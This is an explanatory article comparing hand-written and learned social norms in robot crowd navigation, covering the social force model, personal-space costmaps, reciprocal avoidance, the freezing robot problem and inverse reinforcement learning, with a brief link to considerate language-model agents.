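# Hand-written and learned social norms in robot crowd navigation, and what they suggest for considerate language-model agents

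## Two ways to tell a robot how to behave in a crowd

Social robot navigation is the branch of robotics that deals with robots moving among people, such as delivery robots on pavements, guides in museums and carts in hospitals. These robots have to reach their destinations without hitting anyone, and they have to move in a way that the people around them can tolerate. Engineers have approached the second requirement in two ways. Some specify the behaviour themselves, as rules, forces or penalties with numbers they have picked. Others have the robot learn it from data, usually recordings of people walking or long runs of trial and error in a simulated crowd. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, leave the method open and define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting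 its behaviour so that the experience of those around it "is not degraded or is even enhanced".

### A robot and a pedestrian in a corridor

Suppose a robot half a metre wide is moving down a 2.5-metre-wide corridor at 0.7 metres per second, and a pedestrian of about the same width is walking towards it at 1.3 metres per second. If they start ten metres apart, they will meet in five seconds. In that time the robot must choose which side to pass on, how much space to leave and how fast to go.

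Suppose the robot stays on the centre line. That leaves a strip one metre wide on either side, so the pedestrian can pass with half a metre to spare, perhaps 25 centimetres from the wall and 25 from the robot. This succeeds as collision avoidance, but if the robot had moved towards one wall, the gap between it and the pedestrian could have been about a metre.

Pedestrians notice whether a robot accommodates them or only avoids hitting them. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way, using one of five control programs. One program only headed for its goal and avoided collisions. Participants described that robot as "almost always in my way" and rated it less competent than two programs that picked a side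 to suit the pedestrian and showed the choice early. Their walking changed too. Under the collision-only program, a comfortable clearance was secured on average 0.28 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 1.63 seconds under the best of the others. The participants came from a university population and the robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, so the exact figures may not apply to a busy street.

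A robot's speed affects how comfortable pedestrians feel, even when it steers around them. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) sent a robot head-on towards 32 volunteers while a hidden operator steered it around each of them. Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at 1.4 metres per second and 3.56 at twice that speed.

A safe manoeuvre can also leave someone else to do the avoiding. *SHINE* (2024) describes a real-world test in which one planner sped the robot up to pass in front of a pedestrian who had been walking straight ahead. This saved the robot time but made the pedestrian curve around it. On a larger scale, several delivery robots in Chicago rerouted at once at the end of August 2026 and clogged a pavement, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*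 (2026). Their operator, Coco, apologised and said it took the "safe and considerate operation" of its fleet seriously.

Considerateness here means taking into account how one's actions affect people and agents who did not ask for those actions, such as a pedestrian in a corridor where a robot is delivering someone else's parcel.

Even a considerate robot has to pick a side, and geometry doesn't favor left or right. If the robot and the pedestrian choose the same strip, they block each other, move aside together and block each other again. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) reports that robots which fail to predict people often end up in this "reciprocal dance". People break the tie with a social norm, a mutually expected way of behaving in a shared space that is seldom written down. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) lists passing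 on the right and not blocking others' paths among the norms of navigation. In Goyal and colleagues' hallway, 69% of encounters ended on the same side. The expected side varies by country, however. *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the right as the preferred side in Germany, Spain and the United States, and the left in India, Japan and Singapore.

### Turning a norm into something a robot can compute

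A robot cannot act on "leave room" until someone has made it computable. The usual device is a cost function, a formula that scores behaviour and that the robot tries to make small. Mavrogiannis and colleagues write the problem in a general form. The robot looks for the path τ that minimises

c(τ) + λ · s(τ, τ̂)

where c is the robot's own cost, such as the time it takes, and s is a social cost that depends on τ̂, the paths it predicts for other people. The weight λ sets how much the social cost counts. A separate constraint rules out collisions.

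In the corridor, let s be the number of metres by which the gap falls short of 0.75. Staying in the centre leaves a gap of 0.25 metres, so s is 0.5. Moving over brings s to zero but takes the robot, say, half a second longer. The penalty is then 0.5λ for staying in the centre and 0.5 for moving over, so the robot moves over only if λ is greater than 1. With λ at zero, it always stays in the centre, which is safe but inconsiderate. Someone chose every part of this calculation, including the use of metres to measure consideration. The survey leaves s abstract because researchers have not settled what belongs in it, and notes that the same formula could also describe an adversarial robot.

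A reward function is the same idea with the sign reversed. It scores behaviour, and the robot tries to make the score large. A policy maps what an agent perceives to what it does. In the corridor, it might map "pedestrian six metres ahead, drifting towards the far wall" to "steer the other way and slow down". A demonstration is a recorded example of behaviour for a system to learn from, such as a person steering the robot past a pedestrian by remote control.

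A hand-designed norm is a rule, force, cost or reward that an engineer specifies with chosen numbers. A system acquires a learned norm by fitting its behaviour or its reward to data. Engineers have used both methods to give robots the norm of keeping to the right.

Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) wrote the keep-right norm as a penalty in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their robot loses reward if it is more than three metres from its goal while another agent, heading almost the opposite way, is one to four metres ahead and up to two metres to its right. An oncoming person in that zone will pass on the wrong side, so the robot learns to avoid such situations. Moving the zone to the robot's left produces a robot that keeps left, and both versions resolve the conflict equally well. Johnson and Kuipers instead designed a robot wheelchair that learned to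 keep right by watching pedestrians, as *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) describes.

Researchers disagree about whether it is easier to write social norms by hand or to learn them from demonstrations. Pérez-Higueras (2018), in *Social navigation of autonomous robots in populated environments*, argues that acceptable behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to define mathematically, and that a hand-written reward will capture only simple situations. Chen and colleagues accept that nobody can specify in detail how people walk, but argue that violations are easy to specify and that the specification can be rough. When they shrank the penalty zones by 30%, training took longer but still converged. The two positions are compatible for passing on the right, which is the kind of simple situation where Pérez-Higueras allows that a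 written reward may work. It is less clear whether a list of violations could cover a more complex setting, such as a hospital at visiting time.

According to *HumAIN* (2026), hand-made methods offer safety and behaviour that engineers can explain, but they need a lot of tuning once scenes become complicated. Learned methods avoid much of this tuning but are harder to interpret and can fail in unusual cases.

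### Predicting people and planning motion

A navigation system predicts where people will be over the next few seconds and plans the robot's motion accordingly. In Goyal and colleagues' hallway, the system simply assumed that the pedestrian would keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. Twenty times a second, the planner scored 250 candidate motions, each three seconds long.

Both jobs in that system were hand-designed, but one can be learned and the other designed by hand. Marpally and colleagues describe a common mixture in which a model trained on recorded pedestrians forecasts people's paths and a planner converts those paths into costs. A few recent systems hardly separate the two jobs. They use a model of human motion to generate a path for the robot, as if it were another pedestrian, and the robot follows that path.

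Forecasting first and planning afterwards can fail because the pedestrian's path depends on what the robot does. If the forecast ignores this, the planner can't count on the pedestrian to make way. As the uncertainty grows, the places where the pedestrian might be can fill the whole corridor, and the planner finds no free path and stops the robot. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Mavrogiannis and colleagues see the remedy in "coupled" methods, which treat the forecast and the plan as one problem. But with eight possible directions at each of 20 time steps, the robot and the pedestrian already have 8⁴⁰ joint futures, about 10³⁶, and seven agents have 8¹⁴⁰. No computer can search that many, so every working system relies on some simplifying assumption about how people respond to one another, which has to come from an engineer or a dataset.

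### A matter of degree

"Hand-designed" and "learned" are two ends of a scale, partly because an engineer who trains a system still chooses the form of the model, which features of the scene it takes as input, what the reward measures, and the training data.

| Where human judgement enters | Example |
|---|---|
| Form of the model | Chen and colleagues built their network so that swapping two nearby agents in the input cannot change its output |
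| Features | Kretzschmar and colleagues, whose work Mavrogiannis and colleagues review, described encounters by passing side and change of speed, among other things |
| Reward | Chen and colleagues penalised oncoming agents on the robot's right |
| Choice of data | Marpally and colleagues made sure the robot met at least one person in every run, and preferred crowds, blind corners and narrow corridors |

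Chen and colleagues also examined a policy trained without the penalty, whose reward covered only reaching the goal quickly and not colliding. It developed a passing convention anyway. Two identical agents passed each other on the right, but two agents of different size and speed passed on the left, and the outcome depended largely on the network's starting values and on randomly generated training cases. Leaving the norm out of the reward therefore produced a robot with an arbitrary norm that no pedestrian could be expected to share.

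Engineers can also base hand-designed norms on observational data. In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, Senft, Satake and Kanda (2022) watched how people pass each other in tight spaces and programmed a robot to copy two of their movements, turning the body and sliding sideways. Their 23 participants preferred the robot that turned.

Jafari and colleagues came closer to learning, though they built their detector by hand. They plotted comfort ratings against six measurements of each encounter, used the plots to give ranges of each measurement a weight of 0, 1 or 2, and classed an encounter as comfortable if the weights added up to at least 4. They concede that this is still a learning algorithm, and that a rigorous test would need data they had not used to build the detector. Many "rules" in robotics are also fitted to data. If an engineer tunes a number until the robot looks right in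 one building, that number has been fitted to that building.

### From social forces to vision-language models

The two approaches have run side by side for most of the field's history. In 1995 Helbing and Molnár published the social force model, in which walkers accelerate as if pulled towards their goal and pushed away from other people and walls. The museum guides RHINO and MINERVA, which worked among visitors in Bonn and Washington in 1997 and 1998, still treated people as obstacles that do not react. From about 2008 researchers turned to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would make observed behaviour likely. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural-network policy by trial and error to earn a given reward, took hold in 2017 with work such as Chen and colleagues'; Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*, compare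 more than 100 papers in this line. Large sets of demonstrations followed from 2022. Researchers have more recently used vision-language models, neural networks that take images and text and answer in text. *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2026) cites systems that use them to propose actions or to judge candidate paths. The older methods remain in use, and Goyal and colleagues' 2026 work on hallways relies on hand-written costs.

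Developers of language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, now face a similar choice. An agent that books the last table at a restaurant or rewrites a shared file affects people who gave it no instructions. Its developers can write down how it should treat those people or train it on examples. In robotics, evidence on both approaches comes from simulated crowds, recordings of pedestrians, experiments with people around real robots, and surveys and street observations in several countries. Language-model agents have been tested on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar cultures.

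## Norms written by hand

Much of the hand-written work in robot navigation draws on a formula two physicists devised to explain how crowds walk. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treated each pedestrian as a point whose acceleration is the sum of several "social forces". These forces represent motives, such as wanting to reach a destination or disliking closeness to strangers, rather than physical pushes.

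### The forces

One force draws the walker towards the velocity they would have if nobody else were there. If v₀ is the speed the person wants, e the direction of their destination and v their current velocity, the force is

(v₀e − v) / τ

The relaxation time τ sets how quickly the walker corrects a deviation, and Helbing and Molnár used 0.5 seconds. The average walker in their simulations has a desired speed of 1.34 metres per second, so it accelerates from a standstill at 1.34 / 0.5 = 2.68 m/s², and the acceleration decreases as it approaches that speed.

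A second force drives walkers apart. It comes from a potential, V₀·exp(−b/σ), which is high near another person and falls off with distance b. The force is the slope of that potential:

(V₀/σ) · exp(−b/σ)

Helbing and Molnár set V₀ to 2.1 m²/s² and the range σ to 0.3 metres, which gives 7·exp(−b/0.3) m/s². If the other person is standing still, b is the distance between the two people's centres. If they are walking, b comes from an ellipse stretched along the path they will cover in the next two seconds, because people need room for their next steps. For someone walking at 1.34 metres per second, b is about one metre at a spot three metres in front of them and about four metres at a spot three metres behind.

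Walls repel pedestrians in the same way, with a potential of 10 m²/s² and a range of 0.2 metres. The model also allows for attraction to friends, shop windows and street performers, though Helbing and Molnár left this out of their simulations.

People react less to what is behind them, so the model halves the force from anyone outside a 200-degree field of view, which allows for turning the head. Finally, a random term covers accidents and ties, such as when passing on the left is as good as passing on the right.

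### A walker and a standing person

Suppose an average walker heads straight for someone who is standing still. At a distance of one metre the repulsion is about 0.25 m/s², which hardly slows the walker down. At half a metre it is 1.3 m/s². The walker comes to rest where the repulsion cancels the 2.68 m/s² drive towards the destination:

7·exp(−b/0.3) = 2.68, so b = 0.3 · ln(7/2.68) ≈ 0.29 metres

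A walker arriving at full speed overshoots this point and then steps back to it. The 0.29 metres is measured between the two people's centres, so they end up more or less chest to chest. This rarely happens in a simulation, because a walker who is even slightly off the line also gets a sideways push and goes round.

Doubling the potential to 4.2 m²/s² moves the resting point out to about 0.50 metres, and each further doubling adds another 0.21 metres. The formula keeps the same shape throughout, so the norm about how close to come is set by the chosen number. The other numbers also affect the distance. At the original potential, someone hurrying at a desired speed of two metres per second stops only 0.17 metres away, which at least fits the observation that hurried pedestrians keep smaller distances.

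The wall parameters can also push a robot too close to people. At half a metre, the repulsion from a wall is 4.1 m/s², about three times that from a person. If someone stands in the middle of the 2.5-metre corridor from the previous section, the two repulsions balance 0.74 metres from the wall and 0.51 metres from the person's centre. A robot half a metre wide that settled there would have almost half a metre of space on the wall side but would nearly brush the person's shoulder. Helbing and Molnár chose numbers compatible with data on human crowds, but an engineer who copies them into a robot also copies this tendency to keep farther from walls than from people.

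### Lanes and doorways

The model became well known largely for how its simulated walkers behave in crowds. On a walkway ten metres wide, with people going both ways, the walkers sorted themselves into four lanes. Groups meeting at a narrow door from opposite sides took turns, with several people passing through at a time.

In *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds*, Helbing and Molnár's model produces lanes and turn-taking at doors, though nobody programmed either pattern. Lanes form because a walker who follows others going the same way has fewer people to dodge. People often attribute lanes to a habit of walking on the side where cars drive, but the model treats left and right identically. At doors, once one walker gets through, others can follow easily, so the crowd on that side shrinks and its pressure drops until the other side takes over the door. This account also explains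 why the direction changes more often at wider doors, which the common explanation, courtesy, does not.

So some orderly behaviour, such as forming lanes, needs no written norm beyond "keep your distance". But the forces don't determine whether people keep left or right, much as Chen and colleagues' robots settled on an arbitrary side when the reward did not specify one. An engineer who wants a robot to keep to the local side has to add that separately.

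### Personal space as a cost

Engineers who wanted distances chosen for comfort turned to the anthropologist Edward Hall. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), Hall divided the space around a person into four zones, which he called intimate (up to about 45 centimetres), personal (up to 1.2 metres), social (up to 3.6 metres) and public (beyond that). He based these figures mainly on middle-class Americans. On this scale, the walker in the example above stops well inside the intimate zone, and doubling the potential moves the stopping point just into the personal zone.

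Planners usually express these zones through a costmap, a grid over the floor in which each cell holds a number. Cells containing walls are off limits, and the planner looks for the path through the other cells with the lowest total. To represent personal space, the engineer adds a Gaussian, a smooth hump that is highest at the person and fades with distance. The robot can still cross the hump if it has no better route, whereas a hard boundary at 1.2 metres would close the corridor.

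*COMPANION* (Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi, 2009) built personal space and keeping to one side of a hallway into the robot's route planning. Kirby treated human conventions as tendencies rather than strict rules.

Robots normally stored such maps as a single grid. Once the software had added the cost of a nearby wall to the cost of a nearby person, it could no longer separate them, so it had to recalculate both when the person walked away. In *Contextualized Robot Navigation*, Lu (2014) gave each concern its own layer and had the software combine the layers afterwards. One layer holds the floor plan, another holds obstacles the sensors have just detected, and another holds Kirby's Gaussians. A hallway layer raises the cost of the left side so that the robot tends to keep right.

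Lu also worked out why these humps are so hard to tune. Suppose a person stands directly between a robot and its goal. Let P be the fixed cost of crossing any cell, A the height of the hump and σ its width. Compared with going straight ahead, a path that swings out by a distance y changes the total cost by

2Py − √(2π)·Aσ·(1 − exp(−y²/2σ²))

The first term is the penalty for the longer path, out and back. The second is the penalty avoided by staying away from the person. As P rises, the best detour drops abruptly to zero. While P/A is below about 0.57, the best detour is at least 1.6 times σ. Above 0.57, it is zero, and the robot heads straight for the person, swerving only if another layer marks the person's body as an obstacle. With a σ of half a metre, the robot therefore either leaves about 0.8 metres or more or makes no detour, and changing P or A alone cannot produce a gap of half a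 metre.

The exact threshold depends on the grid, but Lu had the same problem on a real robot. Raising the hump moved the path away from the person at first. Raising it much further sent the robot straight at the person again, because the reduction in cost from moving over no longer offset the added cost of the longer route. In a narrow hallway, Lu replaced the Gaussian with costs that fell steadily from the person's side of the hall to the other. These needed little tuning and made the robot move over early, but in a trial with 30 people they did not significantly change how fast participants walked.

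### Planning for the pedestrian as well

A penalty for moving close to a person works best if that person stays still. In *Human-Aware Navigation Planner for Diverse Human-Robot Contexts*, Singamaneni, Favier and Alami (2021) present CoHAN (Co-operative Human-Aware Navigation), a planner that treats standing and walking people differently.

Each standing person gets two costmap layers that extend up to three metres. One keeps the robot at a safe distance. The other covers only the area behind the person, to stop the robot from appearing suddenly. In one simulated room, the robot passed between a wall and a person who was facing it. When the person faced away, the robot took a longer route on which the person could see it coming.

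For walking people, CoHAN uses a method from *Viewing Robot Navigation in Human Environment as a Cooperative Activity* (Khambhaita and Alami, 2017). The method builds on the "elastic band", a planned path that bends away from obstacles like a stretched rubber band. It also gives people bands, so that the computer adjusts the robot's path and each pedestrian's expected path together. CoHAN does this only for the two nearest walkers, since handling more would be too slow. It also applies a penalty that grows when the robot moves fast near someone or heads towards them, so the robot slows down if it cannot keep its distance.

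The planner switches between four modes:

| Situation | What CoHAN does |
|---|---|
| No people in view within ten metres | Plans only the robot's path |
| People walking nearby | Plans paths for the robot and the two nearest walkers |
| A crowd, or a joint plan that has become stuck | Plans a person's path only while that person is moving |
| Within 2.5 metres of someone and no progress for over ten seconds | Backs away slowly until the robot can move aside, then waits |

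The last mode contains an explicit norm that the robot gives way in a passage too narrow for two. In ten simulated runs of that situation, CoHAN took 48 seconds on average to get through, while a rival planner got stuck in front of the person. The rival did better in a slightly wider passage, where it waited for the person to come through, while CoHAN briefly blocked the way before clearing it.

### Reciprocal avoidance

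Other hand-written norms specify how two agents share the work of avoiding each other. Van den Berg and colleagues published an early version, reciprocal velocity obstacles, in 2008 and later refined it into optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA. An agent using ORCA calculates which velocities would lead to a collision within the next few seconds, then finds the smallest change in the two agents' relative velocity that would prevent it. The agent makes half of this change and assumes that the other agent will make the other half. If several agents are nearby, it rules out some velocities for each of them and picks the remaining one closest to its preferred velocity.

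The robot and pedestrian in the corridor are five seconds from meeting head-on. Both are half a metre wide, so their centres must be half a metre apart sideways when they meet. That requires a relative sideways speed of about 0.1 metres per second. The robot is programmed to move to one side at half that speed, 0.05 metres per second, on the assumption that the pedestrian will move the other way at the same speed. If both do so, they just clear each other. To leave more room, the engineer has to make the robot treat both bodies as wider than they are.

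Two ORCA agents always pick compatible sides because they calculate the same correction and each makes half of it. This makes the method efficient for robot fleets and for moving simulated pedestrians. A real pedestrian reading a phone makes no correction. The robot recalculates many times a second and can make up the missing half, but it does so late. Mundane (2026) points out in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* that ORCA guarantees collision avoidance only among cooperating agents, and that people often don't yield to robots.

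In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the 2008 version in a university cafeteria. The robot behaved erratically and failed to respond to a lone person walking directly at it. They blamed this partly on noisy tracking and partly on the assumption that everyone chooses velocities in the prescribed way.

### The freezing robot problem

ORCA assumes too much cooperation from people, but a robot that assumes too little can freeze because every path looks blocked. Suppose it forecasts each pedestrian's path separately, and the typical error in a person's sideways position grows by 0.3 metres for every second it looks ahead. If the planner avoids everything within twice that error, the forbidden zone around one pedestrian is already 2.4 metres wide two seconds ahead, nearly the whole corridor.

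Trautman and Krause (2010) argued in *Unfreezing the Robot* that the freezing problem has little to do with individual forecasts or their uncertainty. If three people are walking abreast down the corridor, a robot could know exactly where each of them would go if it were not there and still find no gap, even though they would make room as it approached.

Their answer was to predict everyone's path jointly, the robot's included. Trautman and colleagues' later version gives each combination of paths a probability proportional to

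ψ × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × p(person 2's path) × …

The separate probabilities favour paths that take each agent smoothly towards its goal. The term ψ links them by contributing a factor of 1 − α·exp(−d/2h²) for every pair of agents at every moment, where d is the distance between the two. This factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and drops as they converge. The number α sets how strongly the model rules out near-collisions, and h sets the safety margin. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the next step of its own path, and repeats the calculation. The model counts a future in which the robot edges forward and two people part slightly as likely, so the robot can act on it. Trautman and Patel illustrate this in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* with a crowd that is too tightly packed for the robot when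 it sets off. The robot goes ahead because its model includes people making way.

Trautman and colleagues compared the two approaches over about three months of lunchtimes in the cafeteria, using a roughly torso-sized robot that wore a sun hat so people would notice it. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the operator had to stop the robot. When the robot predicted people separately, ignoring cooperation, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe, and it often crept along the walls looking for a free path. When it predicted them jointly, 19% of 108 runs were unsafe. A simpler joint planner, without the detailed model of where diners were heading, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, so modelling cooperation mattered more than forecasting each person well.

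An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how people moved. Neither method was safe above 0.8 people per square metre, a density at which human operators also found the robot extremely hard to steer. The planner also mixes the two approaches, since Trautman and colleagues wrote ψ by hand but learned the models of individual walkers from recorded tracks.

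Joint prediction may also make a robot less considerate, because the robot relies on people to do part of the avoiding. If the model overestimates how willing they are to step aside, the robot will cut in front of them, as one did to a pedestrian in the *SHINE* test.

### A hand-designed planner from 2026

Engineers are still writing new cost functions. Mundane's planner generates 512 candidate motions every tenth of a second, each four seconds long, and blends them, giving more weight to those with lower costs. Its main new element is a lopsided Gaussian around each pedestrian's predicted position. The standard deviation is 0.5 metres behind the person, 0.6 metres to each side, and 1.2 metres in front, plus, in front only, half a metre for each metre per second of walking speed.

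When a person is walking at 1.3 metres per second, a robot 1.5 metres in front of them incurs a penalty of 0.72, on a scale where the penalty at the person's own position is 1. At the same distance, the penalty is 0.04 to the side and 0.01 behind. These penalties favour passing behind people over cutting across their path.

In 300 simulated runs the robot never collided with anyone, while a version that treated pedestrians as stationary obstacles collided in 82% of the runs with the densest crowds. But in those crowds Mundane's robot also ran out of time in 59% of runs, mostly because it was waiting for people to move out of the way. Mundane distinguishes this from the freezing robot problem because the waiting comes from the weight on the human cost (one million, against 1,000 to 5,000 for the other terms), which an engineer could lower when no good path exists. The result is still similar,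 and this planner also forecasts each pedestrian separately. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed lines and circles and never made way, which made the test harder, but the robot knew their exact positions, which made it easier.

### Inspecting and adjusting the rules

The main advantage of writing norms by hand is that anyone with the formula and its numbers can work out in advance what will happen. The calculations above, for example, predict that a walker will stop at 0.29 metres and that a path will jump at a ratio of 0.57. If a robot behaves badly, an engineer can look for the term responsible, change it and repeat the test. Lu's layers make this easier, since the engineer can adjust or remove the hallway layer without changing the others.

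The drawback of hand-written norms is that someone has to foresee each situation. CoHAN can back out of a narrow corridor because its designers thought of narrow corridors, but it has no way to treat groups differently from individuals, which they left for a future version. Lu's costmaps can show that a door is closed but not that it is about to open.

Even in situations the designers foresaw, parameter values that work in one place may fail in another. Lu's Gaussian produced smooth detours in open space but unreliable ones in a hallway. A hospital robot may go from a crowded ward to a corridor full of trolleys in one trip. *Socially Reactive Navigation Models for Mobile Robots* (Melo and Moreno, 2022) addresses this by varying the size of the personal-space cost with the arrangement of the group and the available space. This removes some of the tuning, but someone still has to write the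 rule for varying the cost. Lu also complains that researchers too often publish only the settings that worked and leave out nearby ones that would make a robot collide with someone.

Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) argue in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, much as Pérez-Higueras does, that hand-crafted functions of proximity fail in complex crowds. That claim is too strong as a general rule, because the ψ in Trautman and colleagues' planner is such a function and it worked well in a busy cafeteria. But ψ depends only on distance and applies to every pair of people in the room, so it gives two friends walking arm in arm the same low probability as two strangers about to collide.

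## Norms inferred from demonstrations

An engineer could add a term to the cafeteria planner for friends walking together, then more terms for queues, prams and people who have stopped to read a sign. Each new term needs a weight, and the right weight depends on all the others. In inverse reinforcement learning, the engineer lists the things that might matter to walkers, and an algorithm infers their weights from recorded paths.

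Recordings also allow a more direct method, behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to repeat the demonstrator's action in each situation. Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, prefer the inverse approach because it models the factors that motivate people's actions rather than the actions themselves. A robot that has learned why people swerve can, in principle, work out where to swerve in a building where no recordings were made.

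### From recorded paths to weights

The method describes each path with a list of numbers called features, f(path), such as the path's length or how close it comes to other people. The algorithm averages these lists over all the demonstrations to get f_D. It then searches for a model of walkers whose paths have the same average features.

Many models can pass that test, as Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out. If pedestrians pass each other at one metre on average, they may all keep one metre, or half of them may keep half a metre and the rest one and a half. Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose in 2008, which Kretzschmar and colleagues adopt. They take the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability over the possible paths as evenly as the averages allow.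 It always has the same form:

p(path) = exp(−θ·f(path)) / Z

Here θ·f(path) is a cost function that multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Z scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A path whose cost is one unit higher than another's is about 37% as likely, so the model allows for people who do not take the best path.

No formula gives the weights directly. The computer starts from a guess and improves it step by step, moving each weight in proportion to

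E[f(path)] − f_D

which is the feature's expected value under the current model minus its observed average. Suppose the model's walkers come closer to others than the real ones did. The difference for closeness is then positive, so the algorithm raises the cost of closeness and the model's walkers keep farther away. The process stops when the difference is zero for every feature. This expression is also the gradient of the log-likelihood, so the final weights are the ones that make the recorded paths most probable under this form.

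Computing the expected features takes most of the computing time, because they are averages over every path a walker could take. On a grid, a program can add up the probabilities cell by cell. This is impossible for several people moving along smooth curves, so Kretzschmar and colleagues estimate the averages from random samples of paths.

### Two paths and many norms

Suppose someone is standing in a hall. Path A leads straight past them, is 10 metres long and has a closeness of 1. Path B swings round them, is 11 metres long and has a closeness of 0. In the recordings, 80% of people take B. The ratio of the two probabilities is

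p(B) / p(A) = exp(θ_close − θ_length) = 4

so θ_close − θ_length = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The demonstrations fix this difference and nothing else. Any two weights that are 1.39 apart reproduce the 80% exactly, but they disagree as soon as the hall changes. The last column below gives their predictions if furniture makes path B three metres longer than A instead of one.

| θ_length | θ_close | Share taking B, 1 m detour | Share taking B, 3 m detour |
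|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 3.39 | 80% | 7% |
| −0.69 | 0.69 | 80% | 94% |

A robot with the first pair of weights usually goes around the person even when the detour is long, while a robot with the second pair nearly always brushes past. Both pairs fit the data perfectly, so the demonstrations alone do not determine how considerate the robot will be.

The algorithm reaches the weights in the third row if both start at zero. With zero weights, the model predicts that half the walkers take each path, so its expected closeness is 0.5 against an observed 0.2, and its expected length is 10.5 metres against 10.8. The algorithm then raises the closeness weight and lowers the length weight by equal amounts until they reach 0.69 and −0.69. These weights imply that people enjoy extra distance, and that more of them would take the detour if it were longer. An engineer can exclude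 such results by allowing only positive weights, but the first two rows would remain.

Filming even a few people in a different hall would help narrow down the weights, while filming a thousand more in the same hall would not. If 60% of people still took B when the detour was three metres, the weights would have to be close to those in the first row. Real recordings cover many situations, but the weights are still ambiguous whenever two features rise and fall together. For example, if every close pass in a data set happened in a dense crowd, the algorithm could not determine whether people accept closeness in general or only when they have no choice.

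### Simulated walkers, real walkers and a driven wheelchair

Henry, Vollmer and colleagues applied the method to crowds in *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments* (2010). They divided the floor into a grid and gave each move 17 features: four levels of crowd density, twelve combinations of other people's speed and relative direction, and the distance covered. Earlier versions of the algorithm assumed that the demonstrator knew every feature in advance. Pedestrians can't see the crowd round a corner, so Henry and colleagues assumed that walkers know only what is near them, fill in the rest from experience and keep revising their route. At each step of the recorded path, their algorithm compares expected and observed features over only the next few steps.

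The learned weights favored walking with a stream of people over walking in other directions. In a test that was not part of the training, the robot faced three opposing streams and joined one going its way. Over six runs, its path was on average about a third closer to a simulated person's path than the shortest route was.

Henry and colleagues did all of this in a crowd simulator, which also supplied the demonstrations. The simulated people moved by minimising a cost function that other programmers had written. The researchers showed that the algorithm can imitate behaviour that comes from a cost function, but they did not test whether real pedestrians' behaviour comes from one.

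In 2016, Kretzschmar and colleagues reported a model that used demonstrations from real people. It extends the model in *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012). Like Trautman and colleagues' planner, it gives a probability to each combination of everyone's paths. The probability depends on features such as travel time, speed, acceleration and closeness to people and walls.

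Kretzschmar and colleagues' model treats the choice of side separately, because any path halfway between passing left and passing right ends in a collision. It sorts the joint paths into classes by who passes whom on which side, then learns a probability for each class and how people move within it. One feature records whether two walkers pass on the left or the right, so a system trained on people who keep left will keep left. Another counts how often someone walks between members of a group. ψ lacked this distinction, but to use it the robot must first be able to tell who belongs together.

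Kretzschmar and colleagues recorded four people for an hour in a space of 11 by 8 metres. The participants read and memorised newspaper articles posted around the room and, at a signal, all walked to the next one. This kept their minds off their walking and made their paths cross. A second set of recordings came from a hotel entrance. On both sets, the learned model predicted held-out paths more accurately than the social force model and reciprocal velocity obstacles, even though the researchers had fitted those models to the same data.

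Ten people then watched 40 animations each and judged whether the paths were human or computed. They judged 79% of the real paths to be human, compared with 68% of those from the learned model, 40% from the 2012 version and 35% from the social force model. These results measure how human the motion looked on a screen, not whether people found it polite.

The team also tested the model on a robotic wheelchair in an office. When two people walking side by side blocked the hallway, the wheelchair planned a path that assumed they would make room, and they did. In another run, a pedestrian insisted on passing an obstacle on the side the wheelchair had chosen, so the wheelchair switched to the other side. In a simulated comparison, the learned model never had to stop, while a conventional planner with a safety distance of 0.8 metres was stuck 60% of the time. However, the learned model's smallest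 clearance averaged 0.34 metres, which is inside Hall's intimate zone. The simulation also replayed recordings of pedestrians stepping around a real person, so they made room whatever the robot did.

Kim and Pineau (2016) collected demonstrations from the robot's side of the encounter. A person drove a robotic wheelchair among people in a laboratory and made 17 recordings of one to three minutes each. *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021) describes their method as learning a weighted sum of features seen by the wheelchair's depth camera. The features described how crowded each patch of floor was, how fast people there were moving, whether they were heading into or out of it, and how far it was from the goal.

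The resulting weights are easy to interpret. They assign a cost of −1.0 to a crowded patch that people are leaving and 0.8 to an empty patch that someone is about to enter, so the wheelchair heads for the space a pedestrian is leaving. When someone crossed its path from the side, it passed behind them at about 1.5 metres, as the human driver did. A standard planner that reacted to the person's current position came within 0.75 metres and kept stopping. The speed of the people nearby had almost no effect on the driver's choices, which an engineer writing the cost function by hand might not have guessed.

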